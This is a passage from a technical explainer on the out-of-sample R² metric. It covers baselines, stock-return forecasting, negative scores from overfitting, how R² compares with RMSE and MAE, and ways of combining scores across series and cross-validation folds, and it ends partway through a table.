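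Most series that drift or trend have this problem to some degree, and the formula R² = 2ra − a² − b² from the previous section shows how serious it is. Forecasts that repeat the previous observation have about the same spread and level as the observations, so a is about 1, b is about 0 and R² is about 2r − 1, where r is the correlation between neighbouring values. With a correlation of 0.95, repeating the last value scores 0.90. A model that scores 0.92 on the same series has an error ratio of 0.08 instead of 0.10, so it removes only a fifth of the squared error that remains after repeating the last value.

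Hydrologists use the same formula, under the name Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, to judge models of river flow. A long-standing criticism in their field is that the mean is too weak a baseline for rivers with strong seasons. Suppose a river's flow averages 30 in the wet half of the year and 10 in the dry half, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average. The variance over the whole year is 104. A forecast that always gives the average for the season has an MSE of 4, so it scores 0.96 without any information about rainfall. A rainfall model that scores 0.97 against the yearly mean scores only about 0.22 against the seasonal average.

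Even when a model's R² against the mean is low, a much simpler model may score almost as well. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data on American children from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions and household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and scored them against the training mean. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for those with much higher scores, the elaborate procedure typically predicted little better than an extremely simple one, which the scores against the mean could not have shown.

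A sensible baseline is the best simple forecast available at the time. That might be the last value for a drifting series, the same month last year for a seasonal one, or the training mean for people drawn from a stable population. Where the choice is disputable, a paper can report scores against two baselines, which adds one column to the table.

### Stock returns and the choice between zero and the average

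Stock returns are so hard to predict that a small change in the baseline can affect a model's R² more than anything the model has learned. In the 2000s, Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested variables that earlier studies had proposed as predictors of the US stock market, such as dividends relative to prices. They found that the historical average return almost always gave better forecasts than regressions on those variables.

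Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, took up the challenge with a score that is now common in finance:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²

Here r is the return in a given month, r̂ is the regression's forecast and r̄ is the historical average. Both r̂ and r̄ use data only up to the previous month, so the baseline changes every month. The average goes back to 1871, although some predictors have much shorter records. This gives the baseline an advantage, which Campbell and Thompson accept because real investors also had the longer record.

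With monthly forecasts up to 2005, in most cases starting in 1927, two of the four ratios of company value to price had a positive R², as did two of the five interest-rate and inflation variables. More became positive when Campbell and Thompson imposed limits from investment theory, such as ruling out negative return forecasts. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* reports that newly proposed variables continue to perform poorly.

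Even successful forecasts have R² scores that look tiny, and the highest monthly score in Campbell and Thompson's comparison of valuation ratios is 0.97%, or 0.0097. They argue for judging R² against the squared Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. For US stocks since 1871 it was 0.108 a month, and its square is about 1.2%. By their calculation, a predictor with an R² of 0.43% would let an investor raise the average monthly return by about a third, though partly by taking more risk.

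At this scale, noise in the baseline matters. If returns are independent with a constant mean and variance σ², using the average of the last T months to forecast the next month's return gives an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/T). The table uses this formula and the Sharpe ratio of 0.108 to score two forecasts that use no predictors.

| Baseline | Always forecasting zero | Always forecasting the true average |
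|---|---|---|
| True average | −1.2% | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 1.2% |
| Average of the last 120 months | −0.3% | 0.8% |
| Average of the last 60 months | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Average of the last 12 months | 6.6% | 7.7% |

Against a twelve-month average, a forecast of zero every month scores 6.6%, several times the score of the best valuation ratio in Campbell and Thompson's monthly comparison. Researchers do use averages this short. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026), which studies US market returns from 1927 to 2020, calculates its baseline over the same 12, 60 or 120 months that it uses to train its models. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) trains on 20-year windows but compares its forecasts with the average of all returns to date. Using the same short window for the model and the baseline fairly tests whether predictors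 add anything to those months of data, but it doesn't show that the forecasts beat a longer average, which investors could easily have calculated.

For individual stocks, zero is usually a harder baseline to beat than the stock's own historical average, because a stock's history is often short and always noisy. With 36 months of data, the noise in the average adds about 2.8% to the squared error. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) scored forecasts for nearly 30,000 stocks against zero, and its best models, decision trees and neural networks, had monthly R² scores of 0.33% to 0.40%. Almost any cautious forecast would therefore have looked skilful against a stock's own average.

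The trading firm Jane Street made the same choice for a forecasting contest on the data-science site Kaggle. As *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* describes, the contest divided the weighted sum of squared errors by the weighted sum of the squared observations. This is formula 7 in Kvålseth's list with weights added. A baseline of zero makes sense there because the expected return on a short-term trade is close to zero. It would be a poor choice for temperatures or website visits, which are far from zero.

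For prices, the zero-return baseline is the same as repeating the last value, also known as the random walk forecast. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (2026) uses this baseline to connect R² with the share of forecasts that get the direction right, which typically lies between 55% and 60% in financial forecasting. Suppose every forecast has the same chance p of being right about the direction, whatever the size of the move. The best forecast of the return is then 2p − 1 times the expected size of the move, and its R² against this baseline can't exceed (2p − 1)². That limit is 1% when p is 55% and 4% when p is 60%. A forecaster with a real but modest edge should therefore expect scores close to zero, and forecasts that are slightly too large can make them negative.

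### A gain of 0.047 or 0.067

The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. In *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, Roshka (2026) forecast 93 quarterly series, most of them measures of company investment, first with one model for all the series and then with separate models added for groups of related series, such as technology and healthcare companies. Adding the group models raised R² by 0.047 (from 0.630 to 0.677) when the baseline was each series' mean over the four quarters of the test year, and by 0.067 (from 0.461 to 0.528) when it was the training mean.

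A larger denominator raises R² for the same forecasts and narrows the gap between two models, as in the table for Forecasts 1 and 2. Roshka attributes the larger gain to the training mean, which makes the denominator larger for series whose level has moved, but here the scores fell and the gap widened. Something other than the mean must have differed between the two calculations, possibly the way they combined series and years.

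The error ratios give a more stable comparison. Dividing the grouped model's error ratio by the older model's gives 0.323 / 0.370 = 0.873 with the test mean and 0.472 / 0.539 = 0.876 with the training mean, so the grouped model had about 12.5% less squared error in both cases. Using the older model as the baseline gives the same result, an R² of about 0.125. Scoring one model directly against the other shows which is better, and by how much, without requiring a choice of mean.

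### Why a useful predictor can score below zero

A regression has to estimate its coefficients from limited data, and the errors in those estimates make its forecasts worse. The training mean has only one number to estimate. With n training cases, its expected squared error on a new case is σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a least-squares regression with p normally distributed predictors and an intercept, the expected squared error is

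σₑ²(1 + 1/n)(n − 2) / (n − p − 2)

where σₑ² is the variance that the predictors can't explain even with perfect coefficients. If the predictors are irrelevant, σₑ² equals σ². Dividing one expected error by the other then gives

expected R² ≈ 1 − (n − 2) / (n − p − 2) = −p / (n − p − 2)

A regression with 20 irrelevant predictors and 60 training cases has an expected R² of about −0.53 on new data. On the training data, its average R² would be about 20/59, or 0.34.

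Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives a similar formula for leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each case from all the others. The formula also accounts for leverage, which measures how far a case's predictors lie from those of the other cases. With 60 cases, 20 irrelevant predictors and evenly spread leverage, the expected R² is −0.56. The denominator uses the mean of all 60 cases, including the one being predicted. Using the mean of the other 59 would give a similar score, about −0.51. Uneven leverage lowers the expected score.

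By the same algebra, the regression beats the training mean on average only if its predictors truly explain more than p / (n − 2) of the variance. For 20 predictors and 60 cases, that is 34%. Predictors that explain 20% of the variance would be valuable in most of social science, but they would give a negative average score in this case.

For monthly returns, one predictor and 20 years of data give a threshold of 1 / 238, or 0.42%. The better scores in finance are about that size, and a predictor of that strength would need 20 years of data just to break even. Campbell and Thompson (2005) showed in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their work, that a variable with a real and stable link to returns is quite likely to perform poorly out of sample for long periods.

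Tipton illustrates the problem with smartphone records of 620 people's behaviour, used to predict how sociable they were. In the population, 100 of the recorded variables explained an estimated 13% of the variance, with a confidence interval from 7% to 20%. Least squares would have needed 36% to reach a score of zero, mainly because many of the variables were so skewed that a few people had extreme values. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the true values, but it scored −0.171 because the predictions were spread far too widely.

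Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, scored 0.079 with the same 100 variables. With 600 variables, the least-squares score was −155 and the ridge score was 0.051. Transforming the skewed variables raised the least-squares score with 100 variables from −0.171 to 0.004.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in stock returns. A regression on three well-known characteristics scored 0.16%, but expanding it to more than 900 predictors pushed the score far below zero. The elastic net, which shrinks coefficients and drops some of them, raised the score to 0.11%, and methods that condense the predictors into a few combinations reached 0.26% and 0.27%. The extra predictors contained useful information, but ordinary least squares lost more accuracy through bad estimates than it gained from them.

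### Does the score differ from zero by more than chance?

A negative score can therefore mean that the predictors contain no information, or that they contain some but the model's coefficients are estimated too poorly to use it. Clark and West devised a test that distinguishes these cases when the baseline is a simpler version of the model. *A Power Booster Factor for Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, which proposes an improvement to tests of this kind, describes the standard application, in which an economic model of an exchange rate is compared with a random walk.

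If the extra predictors are useless, the larger model's forecasts differ from the baseline's only by noise. Its expected MSE then exceeds the baseline's by the average squared difference between the two sets of forecasts. The Clark–West adjustment subtracts that amount from the larger model's MSE before comparing the two models. Suppose the baseline has an MSE of 100, the larger model has 101, and their forecasts differ by an average squared amount of 2. The R² score is −0.01. After the adjustment, the larger model has an MSE of 99, which suggests that the predictors contain some real information.

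For a single observation, let u be the baseline's error (observation minus forecast) and v be the larger model's forecast minus the baseline's. The adjusted difference in squared error is u² − (u − v)² + v², which simplifies to 2uv. This is positive whenever the larger model moved the forecast in the right direction, even if much too far. The test checks whether the average of these products is larger than chance would produce.

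A forecaster who has to act on the forecasts should care about the unadjusted score, because forecasts that move too far from the baseline do real damage. Campbell and Thompson mention the adjustment but don't apply it, because they are asking which forecasts were better, not whether returns are truly predictable. If the adjusted comparison favours the larger model but the R² score is negative, the natural next step is to shrink the forecasts towards the baseline and test them again on later data.

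A positive score also needs a margin of error. Hawinkel and colleagues derived a standard error for the out-of-sample R², which measures how much the score would vary between samples of the same size. Their baseline is the training mean, so they multiply the sample variance by (n + 1) / n to allow for the error in estimating that mean. They call the result MST. With q for the error ratio, MSE / MST, their approximation works out as

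Var(R²) ≈ [Var(MSE) − 2q·Cov(MSE, MST) + q²·Var(MST)] / MST²

Var(MST) is about 2·MST² / (n − 1). Special versions of cross-validation or the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the data, can estimate Var(MSE). The covariance between MSE and MST is usually large and positive, because a sample with a few extreme outcomes raises both the model's error and the baseline's. Hawinkel and colleagues estimate this covariance by resampling.

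A model with an MSE of 0.9 on 50 cases with an MST of 1 has an R² of 0.10. If the standard error of the MSE is 0.18 and the correlation between the MSE and the MST is 0.9, the standard error of R² is 0.08 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether the true R² is zero or less gives a p-value of 0.11, so a score of 0.10 on 50 cases is weak evidence that the model beats the mean. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard error of 0.26, about three times as large.

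This method assumes that the cases are independent. Neighbouring forecasts in a time series often miss in the same direction, so 100 daily errors may contain much less information than 100 independent cases, and the formula will make the score look too certain. Roshka dealt with this by resampling whole test years, keeping the two models' scores for each year together. The gain of 0.047 had a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.058. That interval is based on only ten test years, which Roshka estimated were equivalent to about eight independent years because the gains in successive years were correlated.

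## Reading R² together with RMSE

Unlike the R² score, RMSE doesn't need a baseline. *Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015), a guide for chemists who predict the properties of molecules, lists this as an advantage because nobody has to choose between the training mean and the test mean to calculate RMSE. Many papers report both scores, but on a single test set the same model always comes first on both.

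### Why the two agree on one test set

Dividing SSE and SST by the number of observations turns the R² formula into

R² = 1 − MSE / variance = 1 − RMSE² / s_y²

where s_y is the standard deviation of the observations. Every model scored on the same test set has the same s_y, so the model with the lower RMSE always has the higher R². With another baseline, that baseline's RMSE takes the place of s_y. A paper whose new model has both a lower RMSE and a higher R² than its rival has reported one finding twice.

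| R² | RMSE as a share of s_y |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |
| −3 | 200% |

An R² of 0.5 may sound like halfway to perfection, but it lowers the typical miss by only 29%. Halving it takes 0.75.

Researchers sometimes add or drop one of the two measures for reasons that apply equally to both. *log-RRIM* (2024), which predicts the yields of chemical reactions, rejects R² because a few extreme errors can make it very low, and reports RMSE and MAE (the mean absolute error) instead. But RMSE squares the same errors, so it ranks the models exactly as R² would. R² also falls when predictions are systematically too high or too low (Forecast 2, always 5 too high, scores −2.125), yet *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* recommends an error measure beside R² partly because R² supposedly does not reflect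 such bias. The good reason to report RMSE is that it gives the error in the units of the predicted quantity.

### What each number is good for

RMSE gives the typical size of a prediction error. Alexander and colleagues point out that someone who needs melting points mostly wants to know whether the predictions are off by 0.1 °C or by 100 °C. If the errors are normally distributed and the model is sound, about 95% of new values should fall within two RMSEs of their predictions.

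R² measures prediction error relative to how much the observations vary, so it can improve when the predictions don't. In one example from Alexander and colleagues, adding points over a wider range with the same errors raises R² from 0.49 to 0.79 but leaves RMSE unchanged. Since 1 − R² falls from 0.51 to 0.21, the wider data must have about 2.4 times the variance.

The same forecasts can have two R² scores on the same dates, one for levels and one for changes. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) scores forecasts of how much a company's figures will change, instead of their level. The last known figure cancels out of the error, so RMSE is the same either way. If RMSE is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 10 for the levels and 2 for the changes, R² is 0.98 for the levels and 0.44 for the changes.

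Alexander and colleagues suggest that a useful model should have a test R² above about 0.6 and an RMSE below 10% of the range of the observed values. The RMSE condition is usually stricter. If the values are spread evenly over their range, their standard deviation s_y is 29% of the range, so an RMSE of 10% of the range corresponds to an R² of 0.88. Alexander and colleagues also accept that a model with a low R² can be useful if its RMSE is low enough for the job. An error tolerance based on the job is better than either threshold.

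R² is more useful than RMSE for comparing outcomes measured in different units. Cantrell and colleagues chose it partly because their 484 outcomes included amounts, ordered categories and yes-or-no events. If an event happens to 5% of children, predicting a 5% chance for every child gives an RMSE of 0.22. If it happens to half of them, predicting 50% for every child gives 0.5. The rare event looks better predicted, but neither forecast distinguishes between children, and both have an R² of 0.

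### Two series, two winners

R² and RMSE can stop agreeing when they are averaged over several series, for example when one series has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 0.01.

| | Series 1: RMSE | Series 1: R² | Series 2: RMSE | Series 2: R² | Mean RMSE | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5 | 0.75 | 0.2 | −3 | 2.6 | −1.125 |
| Model Y | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 5.05 | 0 |

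Model X has the better mean RMSE and model Y has the better mean R², but the two measures agree on each individual series. X is better on series 1, where its RMSE is half of Y's, and worse on series 2, where its RMSE is twice Y's.

X has the better mean RMSE because its RMSE is 5 lower than Y's on series 1 and only 0.1 higher on series 2, where all the numbers are small. Y has the better mean R² because X's R² is 0.75 higher than Y's on series 1 but 3 lower on series 2. Even a perfect forecast of series 1 would have put X only 1 point ahead of Y there, while there is no limit to how far X could fall behind on a flat series.

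Both averages also depend on things unrelated to the models. Converting series 2 from metres to millimetres changes its RMSEs to 200 and 100. The mean RMSE is then 102.5 for X and 55 for Y, so Y wins. The conversion doesn't affect R², but the variance of series 2 does. If the errors were the same and the variance were 0.04 instead of 0.01, X would score 0 on series 2 and Y would score 0.75, and the two models would tie at a mean R² of 0.375. With any larger variance, X would win on mean R² as well as on mean RMSE in metres.

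A benchmark of eight internet traffic models shows the same kind of reversal on real data. If the series share a unit and large errors cost more, as when one company buys electricity for two buildings, mean RMSE is closer to what matters and X is the better choice. If the series are unrelated and equally important, a relative measure makes more sense, but not a mean that a single flat series can dominate. A user who can run both models is better off forecasting series 1 with X and series 2 with Y, which gives a mean RMSE of 2.55 and a mean R² of 0.375.

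The same conflict arises between periods of one series. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) chooses among models of stock returns by their past performance, and its method needs a separate version for R². That version divides each period's squared error by that period's average squared return, so errors in calm periods weigh more. Its theory assumes that this average never gets close to zero.

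### The argument that R² is more informative

*The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* (Chicco, Warrens and Jurman, 2021) proposes R² as the standard measure for regression in every scientific field. It compares R² with MSE, RMSE, MAE and two percentage measures, MAPE and SMAPE. MAPE is the average absolute error as a share of the observation. SMAPE divides each absolute error by the average size of the observation and the forecast, so it runs from 0 to 200%.

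They first rule out MSE, RMSE, MAE and MAPE because these have no upper limit, so a value of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a terrible one. In their view, an R² of 0.8 indicates a very good model whatever the data look like. R² also allows comparisons between studies that use different scales, such as depression scores from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 10. They then compare the two remaining metrics, R² and SMAPE, on five constructed examples and two medical datasets.

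In one example, the observations are 1 to 100 and every forecast is exact except for ten that are set to zero. SMAPE is 20% whether the ten are in the middle or at the end, although the errors at the end are much larger. R² is 0.63 when they are in the middle and −0.10 when they are at the end. This is a fair criticism of SMAPE, but RMSE also distinguishes the two cases, with values of 17.6 and 30.2.

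Chicco and colleagues state in their methods section that R², MSE and RMSE always rank models in the same order, but they overlook this when interpreting their hepatitis results, which are averages over 100 random splits of records from 615 people.

| Method | R² | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.756 | 0.361 | 0.149 |
| Linear regression | 0.535 | 0.498 | 0.283 |
| Decision tree | 0.423 | 0.546 | 0.157 |

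Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) argue that the ranking given by R² is the most informative, partly because three of the six measures produce it. Those three, R², MSE and RMSE, always rank models the same way on the same data. The decision tree ranks second by MAE and first by MAPE and SMAPE.

Dividing each RMSE by the square root of 1 − R² gives the standard deviation of the outcome (0.73, 0.73 and 0.72), which is the only information the RMSE column adds to R². The MAE column shows that the decision tree's average error is almost as small as the random forest's, but the tree's RMSE is the highest of the three. This suggests that its predictions were very close for most people and far off for a few.

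The first step of the argument is right about units but overstated about quality. In the river example, the seasonal average scored 0.96 without any rainfall data, so a rainfall model that scored 0.8 would be poor. Scores from different populations also aren't directly comparable, as *Machine Learning Techniques for Developing Remotely Monitored Central Nervous System Biomarkers* warns. A model that predicts depression scores with an RMSE of 5 points in both a clinic and the general population would have an R² of 0.31 in the clinic, if the standard deviation there is 6 points, and 0.89 in the general population, if it is 15.

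Chicco and colleagues also treat a negative score as clear evidence of a poor model, but a good model can score below zero on a flat series, and a correct model does so in one of their own examples. In that example, the observations follow the line y = x with a little noise, and the model forecasts the line itself. It scores 0.96 over all 20 points but −16.2 over the first two, because those two observations lie close together compared with the noise. A polynomial forced through the first ten points scores 1 on those ten and about −46 billion on all 20.

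Although R² has no lower limit, a negative score is as precise a measure of a model's error as a positive one. A score of −0.5 means the model's RMSE is 22% higher than that of always predicting the mean, and a score of 0.5 means it is 29% lower.

No journal seems to have published a formal reply to the paper, but PeerJ published the referees' comments in its *Review History*. One of the three referees called the work an "anecdotal evaluation" with no clear standard for judging a metric. Another was favourable but thought it "quite one-sided". The revised version added the second medical dataset, and the journal accepted it in June 2021. The claim that R² is "more informative" is hard to test without a stated purpose, such as ranking models, comparing studies or deciding whether a forecast is good enough to use. Engineers still cite the claim. *A Quantum Support Vector Regression Framework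 for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) repeats it but also reports MAE and RMSE, which is better practice.

### When a small positive score matters

Where little is predictable, both R² and RMSE can make a valuable forecast look worthless. An R² of 0.0055 corresponds to an RMSE only 0.3% below the baseline's. As the discussion of baselines showed, R² against a forecast of no change in price can't exceed (2p − 1)² when every forecast has the same chance p of getting the direction right. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* also gives the exact score of the best forecast:

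R² = κ(2p − 1)²

The limit is the case in which κ is 1. Scaled moves are moves divided by the volatility expected at the time, and κ is the square of their average size divided by the average of their squared sizes. It is 1 if all scaled moves are equally large, about 0.64 if they are normally distributed, and lower if there are occasional huge moves. The paper's estimates are 0.55 for the S&P 500 index of US shares and 0.48 for the Dow Jones.

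The errors of a best forecast are uncorrelated with the forecast, so the average squared move equals the average squared forecast plus the MSE. R² is therefore the average squared forecast divided by the average squared move. Since the best forecast is 2p − 1 times the expected size of the move, the volatility cancels and R² equals κ(2p − 1)².

| Share of directions right | R², S&P 500 | R², Dow Jones |
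|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.0055 | 0.0048 |
| 60% | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.48 |

A forecaster who correctly predicted the direction of the S&P 500 every day would still get an R² of only 0.55, because they wouldn't know the size of each move.

An R² of 0.0055 could be worth a lot of money. If an investor bets on the predicted direction every day and stakes less when volatility is high, the average daily gain divided by the standard deviation of daily gains is about √0.0055, or 0.074. Over 252 independent trading days, that gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 before trading costs, roughly three times that of US stocks since 1871.

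The same skill can also produce a clearly negative score if the forecasts are too large. When a model gets 55% of directions right, the best forecast is only a tenth of the expected size of a move. If its forecasts are c times the best size, its R² is the value in the table multiplied by c(2 − c), which is negative once c exceeds 2. On the S&P 500, a model with 55% accuracy that forecasts moves of the full expected size has a c of 10 and scores −0.44. In the paper's simulations, most of the negative scores came from forecasts whose size was set by a fixed constant rather than fitted to the data.

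Directional accuracy needs a baseline too. If prices rise on 55% of days, always forecasting a rise is right 55% of the time without any skill. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) therefore reports the accuracy of always choosing the more common direction instead of assuming a 50% baseline. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) reports accuracy separately for rises and falls, so a model that always forecasts a rise would score 100% on rises and 0% on falls.

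Models with low R² can also be useful outside finance. Alexander and colleagues predicted the melting points of 154 ionic liquids, salts that melt at fairly low temperatures. R² was 0.17, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the observations, was 0.66. A chemist could use the model to choose which compounds to make first, but not to determine their melting points.

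### When to add the mean absolute error

Because R² and RMSE both use squared errors, a few large misses can dominate both. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and *Towards the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025) notes that the two are equal only when all errors have the same size. For normally distributed errors, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE. The model that was off by 0.5 on 95 points and by 30 on five has an RMSE of 6.7 and an MAE of 1.975, a ratio of 3.4. A ratio that high is a good reason to report MAE and look at the largest errors one by one.

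The constant forecast with the smallest MAE is the median of the observations, not their mean. Chicco and colleagues give another example in which the observations are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and every forecast is 1, the median. Five of the seven forecasts are exact, and the MAE is 0.43, against 0.61 for always forecasting the mean. But R² is −0.35, and they conclude that the method "worked very poorly".

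A model trained to minimise absolute error can therefore do that well and still have a negative R². *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* reports absolute errors beside R² to separate such models from those whose forecasts are inaccurate. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) calculates R² with both squared and absolute errors. In the seven-value example, the version with absolute errors is 1 − 3 / 4.29 = 0.30.

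Absolute error is a poor measure when forecasts have to be added up, because it favors forecasting the median, and medians generally don't sum to the median of the total. The seven forecasts of 1 sum to 7, but the observations sum to 10, so a shop that ordered stock this way would run out. MAE also penalizes large misses too little where one large miss does more harm than many small ones, as in flood warnings. It suits costs that grow in proportion to the error, such as a fixed price for every unit of electricity over or under the forecast. Like RMSE, it is in the units of the data, so averaging it over series of very different scales gives the largest ones most of the weight.

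## Combining scores from many series

A benchmark may score each model on hundreds of series but usually reports one number per model. How that number is calculated can determine which model ranks first. The table shows the R² scores of three invented models on four series of equal length.

| Series | Model A | Model B | Model C | Variance of the observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 100 |
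| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 10 |
| 4 | −4.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1 |

Model A is fairly good on three series and very bad on the flattest one. Model B is slightly better than the baseline on three series and matches it on the other. Model C is excellent on two series and much worse than the baseline on two. Five common ways of summarizing these scores produce four different rankings of the models.

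| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean R² | −0.65 | 0.125 | −0.35 | B, C, A |
| Median R² | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.35 | A, B, C |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.75 | C, A, B |
| Geometric mean of error ratios (lower is better) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.71 | C, B, A |
| Pooled R² | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.68 | C, A, B |

Every model comes first in at least one row and last in at least one other.

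### What each summary measures

The mean R² is the expected score on a series picked at random from the benchmark. Model B has the highest mean because it is never worse than the baseline. This order depends on a single score, since without series 4 Model A would have the highest mean, at 0.47 compared with 0.17 for B and 0.03 for C.

The median R² describes a middle-ranked series. A's median would still be 0.45 if its worst score were −4,000 instead of −4, so the median suits someone who can spot the series with bad forecasts and use another forecast for them. It can be misleading when a model's scores fall into two separate groups. C's median of −0.35 is halfway between 0.8 and −1.5, and none of C's scores are close to it.

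A model's average rank is the mean of its ranks across all the series, where 1 is the best of the three models. C ranks first, first, third and second, so its average rank is 1.75. Average rank measures how consistently a model beats the others, regardless of the margin.

The geometric mean uses error ratios because R² scores can be negative, which would make their product meaningless. Model A's ratios are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 5. Their product is 0.75, and its fourth root is 0.93, so on geometric average A's squared error is 0.93 times the baseline's.

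Pooling adds up SSE and SST over all the series and computes one R² from the totals. Per observation, C's squared errors are 20, 20, 25 and 2.5, which add up to 67.5, and the variances add up to 211. The pooled R² is therefore 1 − 67.5 / 211 = 0.68. This is the share of the total squared error that the model removes, which is what matters to someone affected by the combined errors of all the series.

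### Pooling is a variance-weighted mean

Since SSE for a series equals SST × (1 − R²), the pooled score is a weighted mean of the separate scores. With i numbering the series,

pooled R² = 1 − Σ SSEᵢ / Σ SSTᵢ = Σ SSTᵢ·R²ᵢ / Σ SSTᵢ

A series's SST is its number of observations times their variance. If all the series have the same length, the number of observations cancels and the weights are the variances. Otherwise, longer series also count for more.

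In the example, series 1 and 2 together have 95% of the weight, and C wins because it is best on both. Series 4 has less than 0.5% of the weight, so A's score of −4 on it lowers A's plain mean by 1 but its pooled score by only 0.019. Pooling therefore keeps flat series from dominating the score, but the series with the largest variances can determine the result.

The weights also depend on the units. If the values in series 4 are in kilometres, converting them to metres multiplies their variance by a million. Series 4 then has almost all the weight, the pooled scores become about −4 for A, 0 for B and −1.5 for C, and B ranks first. Pooling makes sense only when the series share a unit and an error of a given size matters equally in all of them.

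In *CESNET-TIMESERIES 24*, Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2024) recommend combining R² scores with a variance-weighted mean. Their dataset contains 40 weeks of traffic for 275,124 internet addresses on a network that connects Czech universities and other public institutions. The weighting suits planning the capacity of the whole network. It is less suitable for detecting attacks, one of the main purposes of the dataset, because the busiest addresses dominate the score and attacks on quiet addresses matter too.

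For RMSE, they recommend weighting each series' MSE by the series' variance and then taking the square root. This gives the busiest series even more weight. At a given R², MSE is already proportional to the variance, so a series with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much.

Each series needs its own mean in the baseline. Joining all the series into one list and computing a single R² against the overall mean inflates the score, because SST then includes the differences in level between the series. For example, if two equally long series have means of 0 and 100 and a variance of 1 each, forecasting each series' own mean scores 0 on each series separately but 0.9996 on the joined list.

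A variance-weighted mean of R² scores leaves out a model's errors on a constant series because it gives that series a weight of zero, while the sum of SSE includes them. In scikit-learn, *r2_score* treats each column of data as a series and computes this weighted mean when multioutput="variance_weighted". By default, it takes the plain mean of the columns' scores.

### Folds of one sample

Cross-validation raises the same choice between averaging and pooling, because each fold can have its own R². The case for pooling is much stronger for folds than for series, because folds are arbitrary slices of one sample and performance on a particular slice doesn't matter in itself.

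Hawinkel and colleagues compared three ways of combining folds in a simulation where they could calculate the true out-of-sample R². Their samples had 20, 30, 50 or 100 cases and one predictor, whose effect ranged from none to strong. They generated 1,000 datasets for each setting and used ten-fold cross-validation.

- **Pooling** divides the squared error from all the folds by a single estimate of the baseline's error. It was unbiased and varied little between datasets.
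- **Averaging with the training data's variance** computes an R² for each fold, using the other nine folds to estimate the baseline's error. It also varied little, but it was too low when the predictor was weak.
- **Averaging with the test fold's variance** was very erratic and far too low in small samples. Some of the bias remained even with 100 cases.

The last method gives poor results because its folds are small. Splitting 20 cases into ten folds leaves two cases in each, and two outcomes can easily be almost equal, which makes the denominator tiny. The expected score of −1 / (n − 3) from the discussion of baselines applies only to folds of more than three cases. With two or three cases, the expected score is minus infinity, so the average over the folds depends mostly on the fold with the lowest score.

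Dividing by the training data's variance avoids tiny denominators, but it probably introduces a different bias. When an extreme outcome falls in the test fold, the model's error is large, and the training data's variance is smaller because the training data lack that outcome. Both effects lower the score.

When researchers repeat cross-validation with new random folds, Hawinkel and colleagues average the MSE over the repeats before computing a single R².

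Pooling also changes the psychology results that Simmons examined. The lowest score among the 15 laboratories rises from −0.881 to −0.151, and the median rises from −0.128 to −0.031. The −0.881 is the average of ten folds at Koç University. One fold scored −8.077, which contributes about −0.81 to that average, and the other nine averaged about −0.08. Simmons compares averaging the folds' scores to averaging the standard deviations of pieces of a sample, which doesn't give the standard deviation of the whole sample.

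### Why the geometric mean suits ratios

Suppose a model halves the baseline's squared error on one series and doubles it on another, giving error ratios of 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the baseline. Their geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, so the gain and the loss cancel.

The geometric mean also gives the same order of models whatever the baseline. For two models P and Q, the baseline's squared errors appear in both geometric means and cancel when one is divided by the other:

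geometric mean of P's ratios / geometric mean of Q's ratios = geometric mean of (SSE of P / SSE of Q)

The mean R² doesn't have this property. In the next example, one series is steady and the other drifts. The baseline is either the series mean or the previous observation, updated at each step.

| | MSE, steady series | MSE, drifting series | P's mean R² | Q's mean R² | P's geometric mean ratio | Q's geometric mean ratio |
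|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 8 | | | | |
| Model Q | 4 | 4 | | | | |
| Mean as baseline | 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
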